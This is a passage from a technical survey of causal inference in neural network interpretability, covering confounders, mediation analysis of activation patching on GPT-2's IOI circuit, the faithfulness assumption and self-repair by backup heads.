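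INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, so the large difference in completeness comes from how they use them. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without a number. The validation probes were therefore not trained on activations like those INLP produces, and INLP's low score may partly reflect their errors on unfamiliar inputs. A validation probe also measures only information a probe can extract, which may differ from what later layers can use. The experiments cover one older model and two concepts with two values each, so the scores may not carry over to today's models. The procedure still applies, and a study that removes "honesty" could report the same two scores, with caution as the concept that should stay unchanged.

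### What a variable leaves out

Mueller and colleagues note that a learned direction is hard to extract from the computation graph. Other parts of the activation may also carry the same concept. In the Gemma experiment, the SAE's reconstruction missed about a fifth of the activation, measured by squared length. If a feature's value correlates with the answer, the cause may be in the part the SAE left out.

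Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, avoid confounding by design. They attach a new output stage to a trained network and let information reach it only through a set of labelled concept vectors, so nothing outside those vectors can affect the new output. However, this guarantee does not cover the original network, and a vector labelled "red plumage" could still carry information about a bird's crest.

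Text the model has already generated can also be a confounder. A model that has just written "I'm sorry" will probably have activations typical of refusal at the next word and go on to refuse. The words already written explain both. If a researcher steers the model throughout its answer, the early changes alter the text, which then influences every later step. The researcher can isolate the effect on a single step by forcing the model to keep the original words. Letting the text change measures the effect on the whole answer, including the effect of the new words.

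Few studies of activations separate these two effects. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) addresses a related problem. It treats features found in a model's successful written reasoning as candidates, because finding them involves no intervention. The next step is to activate or suppress them and compare the results with those for matched random features.

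### Instruments, negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Social scientists have other tools for confounders they can't remove. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022) estimate hidden confounders from recorded proxies. For example, a shopper's job type and postcode can serve as proxies for their preferences. Such adjustments are still uncommon in neural network research, but *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) proposes a mediation method meant to remove spurious effects from the importance scores of neurons.

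An instrumental variable changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no causes with the outcome. A lottery for places on a training programme is an example. Published uses on activations are hard to find. The nearest is *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021), which uses an instrument to train image classifiers that resist deliberately altered images, not to explain their activations. Researchers can set activations themselves, so they have little need for an instrument there. An instrument might help with concepts, which they can't set directly, but a change of wording is a poor candidate because it usually affects the output in ways that don't involve the concept.

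Negative controls are tests that should show no effect if the explanation is right. Researchers studying neural networks often use random features and random directions. Prompt pairs that differ only in an irrelevant way, such as distance in the IOI example, can be more informative because they test for a specific confounder.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) develops a version for mediation and applies it to an experiment in which 136 students watched news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The reports presented the rally as a matter of either free speech or public order. The students' political ideology might have affected both their concern for public order and their tolerance of the Klan, and the analysis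 shows how strong this confounding could be before the conclusion changed.

Studies of activations rarely include such an analysis, though a simple one takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and the refusal rate is higher on those prompts by $g$. A hidden concept that fully determined refusal would have to match harmfulness on a fraction $(1+g)/2$ of the prompts. For the 80-point gap in the constructed example, that fraction is 90 per cent. If the researcher wrote all the harmful prompts from a few templates, many features of the wording could match harmfulness that often.

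## Separating a component's effect from its interactions

Patching a component on a fixed prompt rules out confounding, but the size of its effect still depends on the state of the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched head 9.9 of GPT-2 small in two directions on the same IOI prompts. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted runs raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, but inserting its corrupted output into the clean runs lowered it by only 0.294. Both measurements are correct, and causal mediation analysis explains why they differ.

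### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their health, so the drug has an indirect effect through aspirin as well as a direct effect.

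In a patching experiment, the treatment is the prompt, which is either clean ($a$) or corrupted ($a'$). The mediator $M$ is the component, and $M(a)$ is its activation on the clean prompt. Each prompt can be run with the component's activation from either prompt, which gives four possible runs.

| Outcome | Prompt | Component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | Clean | Clean |
| $Y(a')$ | Corrupted | Corrupted |
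| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | Clean | Corrupted |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | Corrupted | Clean |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the total effect (TE), the natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the pure direct effect (PDE) as differences between these outcomes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TE} &= Y(a) - Y(a')\\
\text{NIE} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\\
\text{PIE} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\\
\text{PDE} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')
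\end{aligned}$$

NIE and PIE both measure what happens when the component switches between its two values. For NIE the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and for PIE it runs on the corrupted one. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. Adding PDE to NIE cancels $Y(a, M(a'))$ and leaves the total effect, so TE = PIE + INT + PDE. A positive interaction means the component's clean value raises the outcome more when the rest of the network is also clean. For head 9.9, the interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so its clean value raises the outcome much less when the rest of the network is clean.

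Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and NIE as that effect with an interaction mixed in. This description depends on treating the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns NIE into −PIE and leaves INT unchanged. Both quantities measure the effect of the same change to the component, but in different settings, so neither is the component's true effect.

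### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl and the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Pearl's definition holds the treatment at its baseline, so it is the PIE above. VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment switched on.

Both conventions are still in use. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, as do *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) and *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat* (Vancak and Sjölander, 2025). Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele in holding the treatment at $a$, as does *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020).

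*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie that shows how much the choice of definition can matter. A drug activates a protein, and the drug and the protein work against a disease only in combination. Under Pearl's definition, the indirect effect through the protein is zero, because the activated protein is useless in a patient without the drug. Under VanderWeele's, it equals the drug's whole effect, because a treated patient whose protein stayed inactive would get no benefit. Readers can't tell from the term "natural indirect effect" alone which number a paper reports, so the paper should include the formula.

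### Noising and denoising

Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to measure PIE. Dividing PIE by TE gives the usual patching score. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run and measures NIE as the drop in the outcome. Wang and colleagues noised the S-Inhibition heads by replacing their outputs with those from prompts where the names had swapped roles.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They show with two logic gates that the answers can be opposite. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a later component combines them. An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, and an AND gate only if both are. With A as the mediator, the four runs give these results:

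| Gate | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising A doesn't change the OR gate's output because B is still 1, but denoising A restores the output completely. In the AND gate, noising A destroys the output, while denoising A has no effect because B is still 0. A researcher who used only noising would miss both inputs of the OR gate, and one who used only denoising would miss both inputs of the AND gate.

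Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the clean outputs of everything before it. A high PIE for a late component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are unimportant.

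To find out which connections matter, researchers can use path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. In the Nobel example, denoising two paths restores the answer, but three paths must stay clean to preserve the answer when everything else is noised. The counts differ because restoring the answer requires only a cross-section of the circuit, while preserving it under noising requires the whole circuit.

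### Why studies of people can't isolate a path

A trial can measure $Y(a)$ in treated patients and $Y(a')$ in untreated patients. Mixed outcomes such as $Y(a', M(a))$ are harder to measure. This one describes an untreated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had under treatment, so researchers would need to know that value for each patient.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the structure in a causal graph that makes path-specific effects impossible to recover. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. Suppose we ask how AZT would change survival if each patient took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. To calculate this, we must give pneumonia its with-AZT value where it affects survival directly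 and its without-AZT value where it determines the prescription. Avin and colleagues call a variable that needs two conflicting values a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

They prove that when there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment don't generally determine the effect. The proof uses two models that agree in all experiments. Translated into the AZT example, they could be these two populations, each with three equally common types of patient:

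| Type | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia only without AZT | Never pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia only with AZT | Pneumonia only with AZT |
| C | Pneumonia only with AZT | Always pneumonia |

In a trial of either population, a third of patients would get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds would get it with AZT. But AZT changes the outcome for everyone in population 1 and for only a third of people in population 2. The effect along the chosen paths depends on how outcomes with and without AZT are paired within each person, which can't be learned from any trial. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception, since effects in them add up.

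### Cross-world independence

To estimate mediation effects anyway, researchers usually assume cross-world independence:

$$Y(a, m) \perp M(a') \quad \text{for every } m, \text{ even when } a \neq a'$$

Sequential ignorability, the assumption behind the study of anxiety and immigration, includes the condition that the outcome a person would have under treatment, with the mediator fixed at $m$, is unrelated to the mediator value they would have without treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this condition alongside three assumptions about confounding and points out that no physical experiment can ensure it.

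The assumption usually fails when the treatment affects a variable that in turn affects both mediator and outcome, like pneumonia in the AZT example. Andrews and Didelez show that it can fail even without such a variable. They imagine a study of whether knee surgery improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A hypothetical gene damages the knee and slows walking in people who don't have surgery. The artificial knee removes that problem in people who do, but the gene gives them worse scars, which lower their quality of life.

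Because of the gene, the same people would walk slowly without surgery and have bad scars after it. The gene isn't a confounder in the ordinary sense, since it affects only one of the two variables within either group. To detect this overlap, researchers would need to observe each person with surgery, return them exactly to their earlier state, and then observe them without it.

An estimate can depend mostly on the cross-world independence assumption. Suppose half of patients would walk slowly without surgery. Suppose also that half of operated patients have a good quality of life at each walking speed, compared with 30 per cent of unoperated patients. Under the assumption, the direct effect of surgery, with walking speed held at the value it would have without surgery, is 20 percentage points. Without the assumption, Andrews and Didelez's bounds allow any value from −30 to +70 points.

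### What the four runs settle in a network

A network can go through the kind of trial that isn't possible with people, because one run doesn't affect the next. Patching therefore gives all four outcomes for each pair of prompts without assuming independence.

This matters because a transformer has many recanting witnesses. Everything an early layer writes to the residual stream reaches later layers both through head 9.9 and around it. The run that gives $Y(a', M(a))$ uses the early layers' clean values to compute the head's output and their corrupted values everywhere else. In a study of people, this would prevent identification, but the program can store both sets of values.

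Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite these bypass routes as a reason to suspect that NIE doesn't isolate a component's contribution. But recanting witnesses and interaction are separate problems, because a purely linear network with a residual stream would have recanting witnesses everywhere and no interaction. Running the four conditions completely solves the identification problem but only measures the interaction.

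Researchers still have to decide which setting their claim is about and check, as with any patch, that the mixed runs don't put the network into an unnatural state.

### What makes interaction large or small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the outcome. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

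$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ over the region between the four runs. For example, suppose the residual stream is a single number, equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the outcome is its square. On the clean prompt, the component adds 3 and the bypass adds 2. The outcome is then 25 for the clean run, 0 for the corrupted run, 4 with only the bypass clean and 9 with only the component clean. So NIE is $25 - 4 = 21$, PIE is $9 - 0 = 9$ and INT is $21 - 9 = 12$. The second derivative of the square is 2, so INT equals the product of the two contributions and the second derivative, $3 \times 2 \times 2$.

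Interaction disappears if either the component or its bypass stays the same between the prompts, or if their effects on the outcome add. The formula also implies that similar prompts should produce little interaction. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by NIE and by PIE, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order.

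| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
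| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison because only the corrupted prompts differ between them. The correlations may exaggerate the practical disagreement because they give every head equal weight and most heads have effects near zero. Small differences can therefore reorder many heads that nobody would include in a circuit.

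Interaction was also rare in networks made with Tracr, a program that compiles hand-written algorithms into transformer weights. Researchers use these networks to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs, to within 0.00001. In the other 30, interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. Effects usually add in these networks because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that ranks components correctly in them may therefore fail in a trained language model.

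### Interaction in the IOI heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names. The table gives averages in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
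| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

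Head 9.6, a Name Mover, shows the most striking disagreement. Its clean output strongly favours the right name when the rest of the network is corrupted, but replacing that output with its corrupted value in an otherwise clean run improves the answer. Noising alone would therefore rank it among the three most harmful heads in the model.

For heads 8.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11, nearly the whole effect is interaction. These heads help to detect the repeated name and steer the Name Movers away from it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name to detect. The outcome measure probably contributes too, because a corrupted prompt about Anna, Tom and Alice mentions neither Mary nor John. Even with a perfect signal to ignore the repeated name, the Name Movers would have no "Mary" to copy. The near-zero PIE therefore reflects the choice of prompts at least as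 much as the function of the heads.

The sign of a head's interaction also doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Induction heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, but for different reasons. Induction heads are useful because later heads act on their signal. When the other heads are corrupted, Negative Name Movers do less damage than the clean run would suggest in some combinations and more in others. Only tests on groups of heads can show which combinations have which effect.

 

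### Interaction between groups of heads

Researchers usually rank components one at a time and then ablate the chosen ones together. The separate effects need not add up to the joint effect. For two components or groups $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction is

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B \text{ together}) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. Ablating either input of an AND gate lowers the output by 1, and ablating both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. For an OR gate it is +1.

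Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large cross-interaction when they ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its output on the paired corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

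With the circuit intact, ablating the 118 heads outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which also measures the circuit's faithfulness. Adding this to the 4.75 drop from ablating the circuit alone predicts a joint drop of 6.19. The actual joint drop is 3.67, and the difference is the cross-interaction of −2.52. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating the other heads raises the logit difference by 1.08, so heads that help the network choose the right name when the circuit works push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

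Interactions between smaller groups of heads show how the heads depend on each other. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-Inhibition heads pass on a signal from the others. The cross-interactions between S-Inhibition heads and Negative Name Movers are all positive. For example, removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 reduces the harm from Negative Name Mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62.

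Testing components one at a time can also understate their importance. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined. The MLPs' functions partly overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing.

Nobody can measure every such interaction. The exact formula for the joint effect of 26 heads has a term for each subset of two or more heads, about 67 million in total, so researchers need a hypothesis about which groups to test.

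### Why Vig and colleagues found little interaction

In their study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The effects add up this way only if the interaction is close to zero, and they checked that condition.

One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation, "was caring", makes "she" refer to the nurse, and the alternative, "was screaming", makes it refer to the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. They used each head's attention weights as mediators. These weights determine how much the head draws on each earlier word.

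For every head and prompt, they measured the effect of switching the head's attention twice, once with the rest of the network running on the original prompt and once with it running on the altered one. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two effects were nearly equal on average. The line explained 78 per cent of the variation, so a head may still interact with the rest of the network in individual cases. The heads also interacted little with each other. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent.

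Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. Changing one pronoun moves both the component and its bypass only a little, and the limit on interaction is proportional to both changes. The behaviour also changed little. In GPT-2 small the ratio rose by only 25 per cent on average, and even a curved function is nearly straight over a short distance. The result is therefore no reason to expect additive effects when the prompts differ more. In their own experiments on a gender-bias task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.603 between the two rankings.

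Vig and colleagues got a very different result for neurons, using prompts with a much larger effect. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. Over all such prompts in GPT-2 small, patching all neurons at once at the profession word produced an average proportional increase of 112.3, while the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0. They concluded that neurons act synergistically.

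Much of this gap may come from measuring a ratio. Two components that independently double a ratio each raise it by 100 per cent alone, but by 300 per cent together. On the scale of logit differences, where independent contributions add, an increase of 112.3 corresponds to about 4.7. If many neurons made small, independent contributions to the logit difference, their separate effects would therefore sum to roughly 4.7, not far from the 4.0 that Vig and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, but it shows that the amount of interaction depends on the scale used to measure the outcome.

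### Errors from leaving interaction out

Ranking components by PIE alone to avoid interactions would lose much of the IOI circuit. Of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, only head 5.5 is among the top 26 by PIE, whereas all nine are among the top 26 by NIE. However, ranking by NIE lowers the four Backup Name Movers that behave most like Name Movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

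Choosing very similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it can also leave the same heads out of both. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the two names, interaction nearly vanished and all four Induction heads dropped out of the top 26. The swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so comparing them with the originals can't show which heads detect repetition, even though the low interaction makes the result easier to interpret.

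Epidemiologists have had a similar debate. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that statisticians often treat this kind of interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry important clinical and biological information. In the drug-and-protein example, the interaction is the entire mechanism, so removing it from the analysis would make the drug appear to do nothing.

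### Reporting interaction

A study can report NIE, PIE and INT for each component from the same prompt pairs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs per pair instead of 144, plus the two unpatched runs. The corrupted activation has to come from an actual prompt $a'$, so zero and mean ablation, which insert values that no prompt produces, don't define a PIE or an INT in this sense.

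Which number should come first depends on the claim. NIE fits a claim that the network relies on a component when it processes ordinary prompts, and PIE fits a claim that the component's output can restore the behaviour by itself. A claim about a group of components needs a joint ablation, because the effect of ablating them together can't be calculated from their individual scores.

Reports of average effects should also include a measure of how much the effect varies between prompts. For 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than its average. A head with an average interaction near zero might interact strongly on many prompts, with positive and negative interactions that cancel out.

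For head 9.9, a complete statement could read: "On 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt containing three unrelated names, restoring this head's output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, and corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.29. The interaction is −2.28." The head therefore carries a strong signal for the right name, but the network barely depends on it when the other heads are working normally.

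## Interpreting an intervention that has no effect

GPT-2 small's three Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and no other head has a larger direct effect in raising that name's logit. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Taken alone, this result could mislead a researcher into thinking the heads hardly matter for the task.

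An ablation that changes nothing can support the claim that a component plays no part only if the replacement value differs from the component's usual output, the network uses the component on the prompts tested, and the measured outcome is sensitive to what the component does. Even then, another part of the network may have cancelled the component's effect or taken over its function, and ruling this out requires the faithfulness assumption.

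### The faithfulness assumption

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines made this assumption central to methods that infer a causal graph from data. As Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, state it, a distribution is faithful to a graph $G$ if it contains no conditional independences except those that $G$ implies. For normally distributed variables, this means that for every pair $i, j$ and every set $S$ of other variables,

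$$\text{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid X_S) = 0 \iff S \text{ d-separates } i \text{ and } j \text{ in } G$$

A set of variables $S$ d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. $S$ blocks a path if the path passes through a member of $S$ where its arrows don't collide, or if its arrows collide at a variable that is neither in $S$ nor a cause of anything in $S$. The graph alone guarantees that d-separated variables are uncorrelated. Faithfulness is the further assumption that uncorrelated variables are d-separated.

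Uhler and colleagues show how this can fail in a model with three variables and independent noise terms $\varepsilon$:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

We can think of $X_1$ as a head's output, $X_2$ as a later component that reads it, and $X_3$ as a logit. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$. If $a_{13} = 0.4$, $a_{12} = 0.8$ and $a_{23} = -0.5$, the direct effect of 0.4 and the indirect effect of −0.4 cancel. Setting $X_1$ to any value then leaves the average of $X_3$ unchanged, but raising $X_1$ by 1 while holding $X_2$ fixed raises $X_3$ by 0.4.

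The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. If each of the three coefficients can lie between −1 and 1, the possible settings fill a cube, and those that satisfy $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$ form a curved surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn at random from the cube have zero probability of landing on it. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) mentions a related defence based on stability, which is that small changes to the nonzero coefficients break an independence that comes from cancellation but not one that comes from a missing arrow.

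### Why cancellation is still a problem

Near-cancellation is much more common than exact cancellation, and finite data can't always tell them apart. Uhler and colleagues therefore study a stronger assumption, that every correlation the graph doesn't force to zero is larger than some threshold $\lambda$. For $p$ variables joined in a single loop, they show that the share of coefficient settings that violate it is at least

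$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{\,p + \binom{p-1}{2}}$$

With ten variables and $\lambda = 0.01$, which is about the sampling error of a correlation in 10,000 observations, the bound is 37 per cent. For ten variables in a tree, the corresponding bound is 9 per cent. Only one route joins any two variables in a tree, so nothing can cancel and the 9 per cent comes entirely from weak arrows. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that later work on nonlinear models confirmed the finding.

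A patched run has no sampling noise, so a researcher can distinguish a tiny effect from none on a single prompt. However, circuit searches usually drop components whose effect is below a cut-off, which plays the same role as $\lambda$. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

Trained weights also aren't random draws from a cube. Training adjusts later layers to what earlier layers write, so a network can learn opposing effects. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was around −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, each layer removes about a fifth of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern was absent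 from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of its training, began to appear by 21 per cent, and then strengthened. This shows that training can favour opposing effects, although GPT-2 lacks the pattern and removing a fifth is far from complete cancellation.

Finally, a network has no noise terms, so fixing the prompt makes each activation a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. In unpatched runs, head 9.9's output is therefore independent of the logits given the prompt, even though an arrow connects them. This is true for all possible weights, so the zero-probability defence doesn't apply.

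Patching avoids that problem by supplying other values, but it can't reveal an effect where the network's response is flat. For example, if the OR gate computes $\min(1, A+B)$, ablating one input has no effect even when $A$ is 1.1 and $B$ is 1.3, so this null result doesn't depend on a coincidence in the weights.

### Overdetermination, preemption and broken chains

Mueller connects such cases to old puzzles about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one throw at a time would not reveal either as a cause. This is called overdetermination, and the OR gate has the same structure. In a language model, a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms might each be enough to make a third neuron predict the name of a country.

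In preemption, by contrast, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablations would find Suzy's throw but miss Billy's. This holds only if the backup is incomplete. If Billy never misses, removing either throw alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers because they measured each head's direct effect on the logits, which excludes any response from later heads.

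Dependence is also not always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in the linear example, $X_2$ depends on $X_1$ and $X_3$ depends on $X_2$, but the average of $X_3$ doesn't depend on $X_1$. In such a chain, the last variable is sure to depend on the first if the middle variable lies on every path between them and the first can give it any of its values. Mueller thinks that individual heads and neurons will rarely meet this condition, because so many paths bypass each one.

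A component with no effect on the output may still help to compute something the network uses. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) found a circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. One feature in it promoted the next number, but nothing else in the circuit explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logits. The new search found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also found a feature for citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Searching for such local effects finds more of the mechanism, but also more irrelevant components.

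Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though preemption was already better documented. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so ablating one of them still makes a measurable difference.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

After ablating the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that affect the logits directly, and called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Of the four that had not behaved like Name Movers before the ablation, two had copied both names equally and two had mainly copied the repeated name. They suspected that the backup behavior was caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

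In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. The behaviour therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit, and the total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

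In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, so later layers must have partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect.

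Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, in models that included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete on average, but it varied so much between tokens that ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the logit.

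Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

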